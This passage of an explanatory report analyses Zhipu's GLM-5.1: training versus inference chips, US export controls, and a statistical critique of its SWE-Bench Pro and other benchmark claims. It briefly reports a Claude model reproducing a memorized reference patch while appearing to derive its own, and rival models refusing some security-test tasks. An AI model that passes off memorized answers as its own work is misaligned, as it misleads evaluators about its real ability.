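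Zhipu described its work for Huawei's chips in the most detail. It reduced the experts to 4 bits and most of the other parts to 8, which let the model fit on one Atlas server. It then rewrote the slowest operations. DSA scores earlier tokens and selects the ones to read, normally in several separate steps on the chip. Zhipu combined the scoring and selection into one step, and merged 13 small operations that prepare the data for attention into another. SGLang lists support for GLM-5 on Huawei's Ascend chips from the day of release.

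Zhipu claimed that one Chinese server then performed about as well as "dual-GPU international clusters" and halved the cost of long sequences. The company did not name the foreign chips or publish speeds, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

Other companies also adapted the models to their chips. Baidu Intelligent Cloud's *Deploying GLM-5 on Baidu Kunlun P800 XPU with vLLM‑Kunlun Plugin* describes an 8-bit integer version of GLM-5 that was ready on release day. Baidu later supported GLM-5.1 with the same plugin. According to Baidu Intelligent Cloud's *Unlocking 8‑Hour Autonomous Coding*, that version handles contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, about a third of the model's full window. Moore Threads had also optimized GLM-5.1 for its chips by June, since PulseAugur's *Moore Threads Adapts Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 Model on MTT S5000 GPU* describes the company's GLM-5.2 work as building on that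 optimization.

All of this concerns inference, which means running a finished model. Training is harder on the hardware because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly for weeks, and small numerical errors can ruin the result. A company can therefore serve a model on chips it could not have used for training.

### US export restrictions

Zhipu's choice of training chips matters because the United States has tried to keep advanced chips away from the company. On January 16, 2025, the Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to provide them with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. US officials alleged that Zhipu was working with China's military, according to eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO*. In a statement reproduced by Geopolitechs, Zhipu said the decision had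 no factual basis and would not materially affect its business.

The listing added to wider controls, under which Nvidia has needed a license since 2022 to sell the H100 to any customer in China. But a company may be able to rent chips that it can't buy. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the US definition of an export was designed for physical shipments and equipment on a customer's premises. The Remote Access Security Act would also give the Commerce Department power over remote access. The bill was awaiting action in a Senate committee when the law firm wrote.

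The Entity List limits what others may supply to Zhipu but does not stop Americans from downloading its models. Zhipu cannot freely buy NVIDIA's best chips, but NVIDIA offers GLM-5.1 on its own service.

### The claim that Zhipu trained it on Huawei chips

No primary source supports the claim that Zhipu trained GLM-5.1, or GLM-5 before it, entirely on Huawei chips. The claim was still common in coverage of the March preview. Digital Applied called GLM-5.1 "Huawei-trained", and Build Fast with AI wrote that Zhipu had used only Ascend 910B chips and none from Nvidia.

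Both were repeating what others had written about GLM-5 in February. The most specific account came from the website Intelligibberish, which wrote that Zhipu used 100,000 Ascend 910B chips and MindSpore, Huawei's training software. That is far more chips than the training required. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. At a third of their rated speed, 100,000 chips would finish in roughly eight days.

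Hugging Face attributed the claim to Reuters, while noting that Zhipu had not confirmed it. But the Reuters report of February 11, citing Zhipu's press release, described GLM-5 as "developed using domestically manufactured chips for inference" and named Huawei, Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin. The wording could mean that Zhipu developed the model on inference chips. The more natural reading is that Zhipu used the chips to run the model rather than train it, which also fits the technical report. The Machine Herald (2026) warned within days of the release that nobody had independently verified the training claim.

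In the technical report, Zhipu discussed Chinese chips only in connection with deployment. It did not say which chips it had used to train GLM-5, but some details of the training point to Nvidia:

- **CUDA:** One of the token-selection routines that failed during reinforcement learning used CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The slower routine that worked came from PyTorch, a rival of MindSpore.
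- **Number format:** The model generated its practice attempts in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that the Ascend 910B does not support in hardware. To serve GLM-5 on Ascend, the team used 8-bit integers instead.
- **Training software:** slime relies on Megatron-LM for training, according to The Machine Herald. Nvidia develops Megatron-LM.

Zhipu probably did at least some of the post-training on Nvidia hardware, but these details don't prove it. PyTorch and Megatron-LM can run on Ascend with additional software, and some other Chinese chips can run adapted CUDA code. The first two details also concern reinforcement learning, so they don't show which chips Zhipu used for the much larger pre-training run.

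In January 2026, Zhipu announced that it had trained GLM-Image, a separate image model, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip*, 2026). That was four weeks before GLM-5 came out, and it may have started the confusion. It also makes Zhipu's silence about GLM-5 more telling, since training a flagship language model the same way would have been a bigger achievement. Tech Wire Asia had earlier reported a plan to fine-tune GLM models on Huawei's Ascend cloud, so Huawei chips may have been used for some of the later training.

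Before its stock market listing, Zhipu told investors that it bought computing services and hardware from outside suppliers, and that from 2022 to mid-2025 it had not relied on any item covered by US export rules. Taken literally, that would exclude Nvidia's advanced chips. But the statement doesn't settle the matter, because Zhipu may not have counted chips it only rented, and the period ended more than seven months before GLM-5 came out.

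## The SWE-Bench Pro score of 58.4 and the size of the lead

GLM-5.1's headline result was 58.4 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, which works out to 427 of the 731 public tasks. GPT-5.4 was second in Zhipu's table with 57.7 percent, or 422 tasks.

### How Scale AI built the test

Scale AI introduced the benchmark in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, described 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects, divided into three sets:

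| Set | Tasks | Projects | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale keeps the tasks private, to check later whether models have become too specialized in the public ones |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases from startups | Scale keeps the code private but publishes scores |

Each task comes from a project's history. The team looked for two consecutive versions of the code where the later one fixed a bug or added a feature, and also added new tests. The changes to the tests became the hidden tests, and all other changes became the reference solution, or "gold patch". A pair of versions qualified only if the new tests failed on the old code and passed with the gold patch applied. The team then ran each set of tests three times, dropped any test that did not pass consistently,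 and had reviewers remove tests that were too broad or had little to do with the task.

The team also left out changes of ten lines or fewer, and the average gold patch has 107.4 lines over 4.1 files. In SWE-bench Verified, the older test that Pro was meant to succeed, 161 of the 500 tasks need only one or two changed lines.

The agent starts with the old code, installed and ready to run, and a written description in up to three parts. The problem statement describes the bug or missing feature in the style of an issue report. Because the original commit messages were often vague or missing, people rewrote them using the surrounding discussion. A list of requirements adds details that the hidden tests depend on, such as the web addresses a new service must respond to. Where necessary, an interface section lists the classes and functions that the tests will call. Without it, an agent could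 write a correct function called "read_date" and fail because the tests call "parse_date".

With a description this detailed, passing the hidden tests mostly shows that an agent can carry out a large, carefully specified change. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that real engineering requests can be much less complete. An agent's skill at interpreting vague requests has little effect on its score.

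### Protection against memorization

The tasks come from real projects, so later versions of the code contain the correct answers. A model trained on those versions might reproduce a fix from memory.

Scale tried to prevent this in two ways. For the public and held-out sets, it used only projects under copyleft licenses such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release the source code on the same terms. Scale expected AI companies to keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons. For the commercial set, it obtained code that had never been public.

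The license may deter developers from training on the public set, but the code is on the open internet and nothing technical stops them. Anthropic filters its training data for benchmark material and still found some signs of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro and two related tests. On one problem, a Claude model worked out and tested its own solution, then ended with a patch containing the exact helper functions from the reference solution.

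Zhipu's model card for GLM-5.1 does not report such a check, and without the training data, outsiders cannot tell how much, if at all, memorization contributed to the 58.4.

A score on the commercial set would be better evidence, but Scale lists none for GLM-5.1. Other models' results suggest that the ranking could be different there. According to Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, Scale measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 47.1 percent and GPT-5.4 at 43.4 on the commercial tasks, while GPT-5.4 led by 59.1 to 51.9 on the public ones. With only 276 commercial tasks, Claude's 3.7-point lead on them could easily be chance. Both models did worse on the private commercial code, perhaps because it is harder, because they had seen some of the public code before, or both.

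### OpenAI's move away from SWE-bench Verified

GPT-5 led the first SWE-Bench Pro results with 23.3 percent, when the best agents had passed 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Developers kept quoting Verified in their announcements, but by early 2026 it no longer separated the best models well. Its top score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months.

On February 23, 2026, six weeks before the release of GLM-5.1, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had put together in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138, or about 82 tasks, roughly one in six of the whole benchmark.

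Most of the flawed tasks had tests so narrow that they rejected correct work. In one, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation" that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. The interface section in SWE-Bench Pro is meant to prevent this kind of failure. Other tests checked more than the task described. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

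The other problem was memorization. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, and Gemini could do so when given only a task's identification number.

OpenAI recommended that developers report results on the public set of SWE-Bench Pro until better tests were ready, but it did not claim that Pro was free of contamination. The same probing found some memorized material there too, although the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word. The recommendation helped make Pro the first coding score competitors looked at in April.

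### The April table and its margin of error

Zhipu's model card, in a copy on Hugging Face, has SWE-Bench Pro scores for eight models. The task counts below follow from the percentages:

| Model | Score | Tasks solved | Tasks behind GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 58.4 | 427 | |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 422 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.3 | 419 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.6 | 414 | 13 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.2 | 411 | 16 |
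| GLM-5 | 55.1 | 403 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 | 396 | 31 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.8 | 393 | 34 |

Some reposts of the table swap the figures for Claude and Gemini, which puts Claude 31 tasks behind GLM-5.1 instead of eight.

The 731 tasks are a sample of the work a programmer might give a model, and another sample of the same size would produce a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For a share p of n tasks it is

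√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.584 × 0.416 / 731) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends roughly twice that far in each direction, so GLM-5.1's runs from 54.8 to 62.0. All the other models in the table except Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 have scores inside it. Scale uses the same kind of calculation for its own results, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* attaches a margin of 3.56 points to GPT-5.4's score.

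A difference between two scores is less certain than either score, because both contain error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, nearly four times GLM-5.1's 0.7-point lead over GPT-5.4. Two equally good models would score at least 0.7 points apart in almost four out of five such comparisons.

This calculation treats the tasks as independent, but the public tasks come from 11 projects. Scale Labs reported that nearly every model solved fewer than 10 percent of the tasks in some projects, while some models solved more than half in others. A model that happens to suit two or three of the 11 projects can gain many tasks, so the uncertainty about its performance on other software is larger than 1.8 points. The formula also does not account for the broken tasks that auditors later found in the public set.

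### What a paired comparison would add

The independence assumption also leaves out the fact that GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard selection would have affected both. A paired comparison uses this fact by comparing the two models' results on each task.

Only tasks that one model solves and the other fails are evidence of which is better. Suppose GLM-5.1 solved 75 tasks that GPT-5.4 failed, and GPT-5.4 solved 70 that GLM-5.1 failed. If the models were equally good, each of those 145 tasks would be like a coin toss, and the number of heads in 145 tosses typically differs from an even split by about six. Chance alone would therefore typically give one model a lead of about 12 tasks, so a lead of five would be very weak evidence that GLM-5.1 is better.

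A five-task lead would be inconclusive even in the most favorable case, in which GLM-5.1 solved everything GPT-5.4 solved and five tasks more. Five coin tosses all come up the same way one time in 16, which misses the usual significance threshold of one in 20. The eight-task lead over Claude could reach the threshold only if the two models got different results on no more than 12 of the 731 tasks.

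Two models from different companies are very unlikely to differ on fewer than 2 percent of tasks, because even a single model's results vary more than that between harnesses. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a paired experiment on 58 chains of coding requests, in which each model worked in several harnesses. The same model got the same verdict in a second harness on only 67 to 90 percent of the chains.

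Comparing the models task by task would be more helpful for GLM-5.1 and GLM-5. GLM-5.1's gain of 24 tasks is only about 1.3 standard errors when the scores are treated as independent. In a paired comparison, the gain would be statistically clear if the two models' results differed on fewer than about 150 tasks, which is plausible for two versions of the same network. Zhipu's table gives only the totals, so the paired comparison can't be made from it.

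Averaging several runs would also help, since an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. It would not reduce the uncertainty from the limited selection of tasks.

### The harness problem

The models were tested under different conditions, which is a bigger concern than statistical error. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, reran several models on the 731 public tasks and got quite different results from those their developers had reported. OpenAI had reported 57.7 percent for GPT-5.4, but in CAIS's runs it scored 50.5 percent in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line, and 54.7 percent in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

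The harness affected the smaller GPT models' scores even more. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 38.3 percent in Terminus-2 to 50.7 in Codex, and GPT-5.4 nano rose from 37.4 to 52.1. Changing only the harness thus raised nano's score by 14.7 points, more than three times the gap between first and last place in Zhipu's table. This is probably because OpenAI trains its models to work with the tools in Codex, and smaller models adapt less well to a bare command line.

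Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, scored higher in Terminus-2 (56.7) than Anthropic had reported (53.4), and Opus 4.5 scored about the same (51.4 against 51.6). Opus 4.6 therefore led GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in CAIS's Terminus-2 runs but trailed it by 4.3 points in the two developers' own figures.

CAIS gave each task eight processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and a 100-minute limit. It also hid the project's version history and blocked GitHub, because an agent with a command line could otherwise look up the real fix. Those restrictions may explain part of the difference between 54.7 and 57.7, but the three-point gap could also be chance.

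Scale's own runs used a third harness, mini-swe-agent. Together, the results for the leading models look like this:

| Model | Zhipu's table | The developer | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex | Scale, mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 58.4 | 58.4 | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.3 | 53.4 | 56.7 | | 51.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 | 54.2 | | | 46.1 |

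GLM-5.1's 58.4 is higher than every other figure here except Scale's 59.1 for GPT-5.4, which would put it second. GLM-5.1's row has no outside result, as neither CAIS nor Scale published a run of it on the full public set under the conditions they used for its rivals.

Limits on time and steps also affect scores. GPT-5 went from 23.3 percent in the original paper to 41.8 on Scale's current list, though the higher score may also reflect a different reasoning setting. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports 35.5 percent for GLM-4.5 with up to 250 turns per task, while Scale Labs lists the newer GLM-4.6 at 9.7. Scale ran some entries on the Scale Labs list with a cost cap and a limit of 50 turns, probably including GLM-4.6, so the lower score doesn't mean Zhipu's models were getting worse.

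The one independent run of GLM-5.1, reported in CodeAgentBench's *SWE-Bench-Pro agent results* (2026), covered 151 of the benchmark's tasks with three attempts at each. Using the OpenCode harness, the model succeeded in 24.3 percent of its attempts. This does not mean that Zhipu's 58.4 was inflated, because the best entry, GPT-5.3-Codex, also scored well below its developer's figure. It solved only 37.7 percent of the tasks, even counting a success on any of its three attempts, while OpenAI reported 56.8 for it on the full set. The 151 tasks were evidently harder than the full set, or the conditions were stricter.

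Later results for Zhipu's models leave it unclear how sensitive GLM-5.1 was to its harness. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a paper on a revised version of the benchmark, GLM-5.3's score varied by only 0.9 points across three harnesses, compared with 7.5 for the model Inkling. But GLM-5.3 solved about 96 percent of those tasks in every harness, which left little room for variation. In the BOBA experiment, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29.3 points lower in Codex than in mini-swe-agent.

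### Zhipu's settings and the sources of its rivals' scores

Zhipu ran GLM-5.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The browser company Tabbit lists the settings in its summary of Zhipu's announcement, *GLM-5.1*, but warns that it could not recheck the original. The context window was 200,000 tokens, and the model could generate up to 32,768 tokens at once. The temperature was 1, so the software picked tokens at random according to the model's own probabilities, and a "top-p" setting of 0.95 excluded the least likely ones. With these settings, a second run would not give exactly the same score. Tabbit reports five runs for one of Zhipu's Terminal-Bench results but does not give the number of runs for SWE-Bench Pro.

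Zhipu seems to have copied at least some of its rivals' scores. Its figures for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro match those Anthropic collected from the developers' own publications. Its figures for Qwen3.6-Plus and MiniMax M2.7 match a ranking that Quesma (2026) compiled from self-reported results on April 6, the day before GLM-5.1's release. The developers of these models did not necessarily use OpenHands, so the five-task lead over GPT-5.4 may be based on runs in different harnesses.

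Anthropic's own figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 53.4, which Quesma also used, but Zhipu's table lists 57.3. Zhipu may have run Claude itself or taken the score from someone else's test. The table does not mark the entry, although asterisks elsewhere flag rival scores obtained under different conditions. Anthropic's figure would have given GLM-5.1 a larger lead over Claude, 5.0 points instead of 1.1.

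Kimi K2.5's 53.8 was probably also Zhipu's own measurement. That score would have put Kimi in Quesma's top ten, where Claude Opus 4.6 came last with 53.4, but Kimi is not there. GLM-5 is also missing, despite scoring 55.1 in Zhipu's table. Zhipu probably tested GLM-5 the same way as GLM-5.1. If so, the 3.3-point gain between them is a fairer comparison than any with closed models.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the claim to be first

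Anthropic published a higher score than GLM-5.1's on the same day, April 7. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported 77.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, averaged over five runs of the 731 tasks at the model's highest effort setting. That is 19.4 points above GLM-5.1, or about 142 tasks. The gap is too large for sampling error to plausibly explain, and it exceeds the 14.7-point swing that CAIS measured for GPT-5.4 nano.

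Anthropic also tested whether memorization could explain the score. A Claude model compared every patch with the reference solution and estimated how likely it was that the patch had been memorized. Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the suspicious tasks, using a range of cutoffs. At its main setting, which removed 8 to 15 percent of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench tests, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The full lead on SWE-Bench Pro was 24.4 points. The method can miss memorized code that looks original, but it would have to miss a lot of it to explain a lead that large.

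Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, while anyone could download GLM-5.1. Going by reported scores, Zhipu's claim can therefore still hold for generally available models, but for all models with published results, it was out of date within a day at most.

Some products built on existing models had also scored higher before April 7. Blitzy, a coding system that Quesma had tested itself, led Quesma's ranking with 66.5 percent. GPT-5.3-Codex combined with a search tool from Morph came second with 59.1, compared with 56.8 without the tool. Quesma listed such products as "agents", separately from plain models. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how much software one counts as part of the model. In the same ranking, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 55.4, ahead of the newer Opus 4.6 at 53.4.

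GLM-5.1's claim to the lead is strongest among open-weight models. The closest one from another company, MiniMax M2.7, solved 16 fewer tasks. That gap is also within the margin of error, but no open-weight model had a higher reported score. Roughly matching GPT-5.4 on this test was a notable result for a downloadable model, even without a clear win.

According to *GLM-5.1*, a developer's post on Hashnode, GLM-5.1 held first place for nine days if Mythos Preview is excluded. Claude Opus 4.7 later passed it clearly, with a reported 64.3 percent. GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 each have a reported score of 58.6 percent, or 428 tasks solved, one more than GLM-5.1.

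## GLM-5.1 on other tests of coding, tools and reasoning

GLM-5.1 came first in only three of the 18 rows in the results table that Zhipu published with it: SWE-Bench Pro, the security test CyberGym, and a version of BrowseComp for which the table has no scores from closed models. Claude Opus 4.6, which Zhipu described as GLM-5.1's equal overall, scored higher in 13 of the 16 rows that list both. GPT-5.4 scored higher in 11 of 16, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 split their 16 rows evenly.

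The scores below come from a copy of the model card on Hugging Face, ordered by GLM-5.1's gain over GLM-5:

| Test | GLM-5 | GLM-5.1 | Change | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 48.3 | 68.7 | +20.4 | Claude Opus 4.6, 66.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Terminus-2) | 56.2 | 63.5 | +7.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 68.5 |
| NL2Repo | 35.9 | 42.7 | +6.8 | Claude Opus 4.6, 49.8 |
| BrowseComp with context management | 75.9 | 79.3 | +3.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 85.9 |
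| Tool-Decathlon | 38.0 | 40.7 | +2.7 | GPT-5.4, 54.6 |
| MCP-Atlas | 69.2 | 71.8 | +2.6 | Qwen3.6-Plus, 74.1 |
| τ³-Bench | 69.2 | 70.6 | +1.4 | GPT-5.4, 72.9 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 82.5 | 83.8 | +1.3 | GPT-5.4, 91.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.5 | 31.0 | +0.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 45.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 86.0 | 86.2 | +0.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 95.4 | 95.3 | −0.1 | GPT-5.4, 98.7 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 82.8 | 82.6 | −0.2 | GPT-5.4, 91.8 |
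| HMMT, November 2025 | 96.9 | 94.0 | −2.9 | Claude Opus 4.6, 96.3 |

The model uses tools over many steps in the top seven tests and answers questions in the bottom six. The further training that produced GLM-5.1 therefore seems to have improved its work as an agent but barely changed its knowledge and mathematical ability.

### Coding

In NL2Repo, an agent writes a whole software repository from a description, whereas in SWE-Bench Pro it starts from existing code. GLM-5.1 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 (41.3) on NL2Repo and well above Gemini 3.1 Pro (33.4), but 7.1 points below Claude. Lushbinary's *GLM-5.1 Benchmarks Breakdown* wrongly lists NL2Repo among the tests GLM-5.1 led, while The Decoder gives the correct order.

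Zhipu's table has two rows for Terminal-Bench 2.0, the command-line test. In the first, which uses the Terminus-2 harness, GLM-5.1 came third behind Gemini and Claude (65.4), and GPT-5.4 has no score. The second gives each developer's best reported result in any harness, which was 69.0 for GLM-5.1 in Claude Code and 75.1 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex. The six-point difference is weak evidence about the models themselves, because CAIS found that moving GPT-5.4 from Terminus-2 to Codex raised its SWE-Bench Pro score by 4.2 points.

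Zhipu's settings also differed between the two rows. According to Tabbit's *GLM-5.1*, the Terminus-2 runs had a three-hour limit and allowed up to 8,192 tokens of output at a time. In Claude Code, Zhipu removed the time limit, allowed 131,072 tokens and averaged five runs. GLM-5.1 scored 5.5 points higher in Claude Code, which may be due to the harness, the additional time or the longer output.

The maintainer zRzRzRzRzRzRzR raised the figure from 66.5 to 69.0 in *update bench*, an edit to the official model card, without giving a reason. This is why VentureBeat and other early reports give 66.5.

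The 7.3-point gain over GLM-5 in Terminus-2 is also hard to interpret. Zhipu appears to have copied GLM-5's score of 56.2 from that model's February card on Hugging Face. The card's notes describe a context window of 128,000 tokens, while GLM-5.1 had 200,000. The card also gives GLM-5 a score of 60.7 on a version of the test from which Zhipu had removed ambiguous instructions. Rewording the tasks alone thus raised GLM-5's score by 4.5 points, more than half of GLM-5.1's reported gain.

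### Security and tool use

In CyberGym, an agent gets the source code of a real program and a description of a known security flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Zhipu ran GLM-5.1 in Claude Code once on each of the 1,507 tasks, with no web access and a limit of 250 minutes per task. Its 2.1-point lead over Claude amounts to about 32 tasks. The standard error of the difference, calculated with the same formula as for SWE-Bench Pro, is 1.7 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

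GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.3 and 38.8, but Zhipu acknowledged that both had refused some tasks for safety reasons. GPT-5.4 needed to solve about 36 more tasks to match GLM-5.1. Without a count of refusals, it is unclear how much of GLM-5.1's lead comes from skill and how much from looser safety limits. The official model card at first left both models' scores blank, which was arguably the better choice.

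The improvement over GLM-5 is much too large to be due to chance, though here too Zhipu changed GLM-5's score, from 43.2 on its own card in February to 48.3 on GLM-5.1's card in April, probably because it ran the test again. Claude Mythos Preview was far ahead, as on SWE-Bench Pro. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks* reports Anthropic's figure of 83.1 for that model.

The tests of general tool use had mixed results:

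- **MCP-Atlas** has models answer requests by calling outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. GLM-5.1 beat GPT-5.4 (67.2) and Gemini (69.2) but trailed Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude (73.8). Zhipu used the 500 public tasks, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge.
- **Tool-Decathlon** sets long jobs that involve several everyday applications. This was GLM-5.1's weakest result among the agent tests, almost 14 points behind GPT-5.4. MiniMax M2.7, which did worse than GLM-5.1 on most of the other tests, scored 46.3.
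- **τ³-Bench** simulates customer service, where the model has to follow a company's rules while helping a customer. Scores were close together, and GLM-5.1 was 2.3 points behind GPT-5.4.
- **Vending Bench 2** has a model run a simulated vending machine business and measures the money it ends up with. GLM-5.1 finished with $5,634, which was 27 percent more than GLM-5. GPT-5.4 made $6,144 and Claude $8,018, while Gemini made only $911.

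Gemini led the table on Terminal-Bench, web search and graduate-level science despite its $911 result, so any one row is a poor guide to a model's overall ability.

### Reasoning and mathematics

GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GLM-5.1 scored 86.2 and Gemini 94.3, so GLM-5.1 got 13.8 percent of the questions wrong, more than twice Gemini's 5.7 percent. Three other Chinese models also did better than GLM-5.1: Qwen3.6-Plus (90.4), Kimi K2.5 (87.6) and MiniMax M2.7 (87.0).

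On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, GLM-5.1 scored 14 points below Gemini. When the models could use tools, that gap disappeared: GLM-5.1 scored 52.3, Claude 53.1, GPT-5.4 52.1 and Gemini 51.4. Zhipu's table marks the three rival scores as measured under different conditions, so the order means little. But tools raised GLM-5.1's score by 21 points and Gemini's by only six, which suggests that looking things up can make up for much of the knowledge GLM-5.1 lacks.

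The other four tests are mathematics problems with short answers. AIME and HMMT are American student competitions, and IMOAnswerBench has problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. GLM-5.1's scores are very close to GLM-5's. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the 0.1-point change there is a small fraction of one problem. The 2.9-point drop on the November HMMT is about one problem in a contest of similar length. GLM-5 had the highest score in that row, ahead of every closed model, and GLM-5.1 fell to sixth of nine. These results are weak evidence that the new training hurt the model's mathematics, but they show no sign that it helped.

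### Independent measurements from spring 2026

Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of models, combines ten evaluations into its Intelligence Index, including tests of coding, science questions, office work and factual knowledge. In February, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GLM-5 a score of 50, eight points above GLM-4.7. GLM-5.1 scored only one point higher in April, at 51, according to DeepLearning.AI's article. That was the highest score of any open-weight model, but it was below Claude Opus 4.6 at 53 and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both at 57.

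Later figures for GLM-5.1 on the same index are much lower. Tabbit lists 41 in August, and Doubleword's *GLM-5.1* lists 26.1 on version 4.3. Artificial Analysis revises the index as models improve, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

Some outside results can be compared directly with Zhipu's. *GLM-5.1 (Reasoning)*, a page whose overall score matches Artificial Analysis's, lists 86.8 on GPQA, slightly above Zhipu's figure, and 28.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, three points below Zhipu's. LayerLens' *GLM 5.1 on AIME 2026* reports 93.3 percent, or 28 of 30 problems, compared with Zhipu's 95.3.

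GLM-5.1's best independent result came from Arena's coding leaderboard, where users give a task to two unnamed models and vote for the better result. Arena (2026) rated GLM-5.1 at 1530 on April 9, in third place behind two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 at 1548 and 1542. The rating came from only 1,046 votes and had a margin of error of 20 points either way, so the model's true rank could have been anywhere from first to fourth.

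On this kind of scale, a model rated d points above another should win a share of their contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

GLM-5 had a rating of 1439, so d is 91 and GLM-5.1 should beat it about 63 percent of the time. GLM-5.1 should beat the highest-rated OpenAI model on the list, at 1457, about 60 percent of the time. These leads are substantial, but they measure what voters prefer, and a voter may not notice a bug that a hidden test would catch.

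GLM-5.1 did less well in Arena's ranking for general conversation. MUFG's *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026), which reproduces the list from April 8, shows it in 14th place. The 13 models above it all came from four American companies, Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenAI. GPT-5.4 was sixth at high reasoning effort, and a separate entry for GPT-5.4 was 16th.

The research group Epoch AI also scored GLM-5.1 on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. The model scored 150.7, with an uncertainty range of 147.3 to 156.8. GLM-5 scored 146.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored between 155 and 156.3. The closed models with the closest scores were Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, at 150.7 and GPT-5 Pro, from October, at 150.5. Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 153.4 in November. By this estimate, GLM-5.1 was roughly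 five to six months behind the leading American companies, although the uncertainty ranges are wide enough that the gap could be smaller or larger.

Tests on real code repositories complete the picture, but each has a limitation:

- **SWE-bench Verified:** *AI Coding Benchmarks* (2026) lists runs by Vals AI, another independent tester. GLM-5.1 solved 76.4 percent, against 78.2 for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 78.8 for Gemini. The gap to first place is 12 of 500 tasks. But this is the test that OpenAI had abandoned because of flawed tasks and memorization.
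- **SWE-rebench:** The test of fresh issues that Zhipu had used for GLM-5 runs every model in the same harness, according to Nebius' *SWE-rebench*. According to AI Productivity, the February round used issues filed between January 2 and March 1, 2026. AI Radar's *SWE-rebench* lists GLM-5 at 62.8 percent, level with GPT-5.4 at medium effort and 2.5 points behind Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1 is not among the results it reports. The round also had only 57 tasks, which gives a standard error of about six points.
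- **EvoCode-Bench:** *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), published in May, gives an agent a series of requests that build on one another. GLM-5.1 scored 36.2, against 44.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 54.0 for the newer Opus 4.7. It completed 15.4 percent of the tasks in full, while Opus 4.6 completed 34.6 percent. All the completion rates fit a set of 26 tasks, which would make this four tasks against nine.

In June, a contributor to GLM-5.1's Hugging Face page added another result, on SkillsBench, where agents receive written guidance for each kind of task. The model scored 58.4 with the OpenHands harness. Zhipu reported the same score with the same harness on SWE-Bench Pro, but the two results are unrelated.

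### Did Zhipu tune the model to benchmarks?

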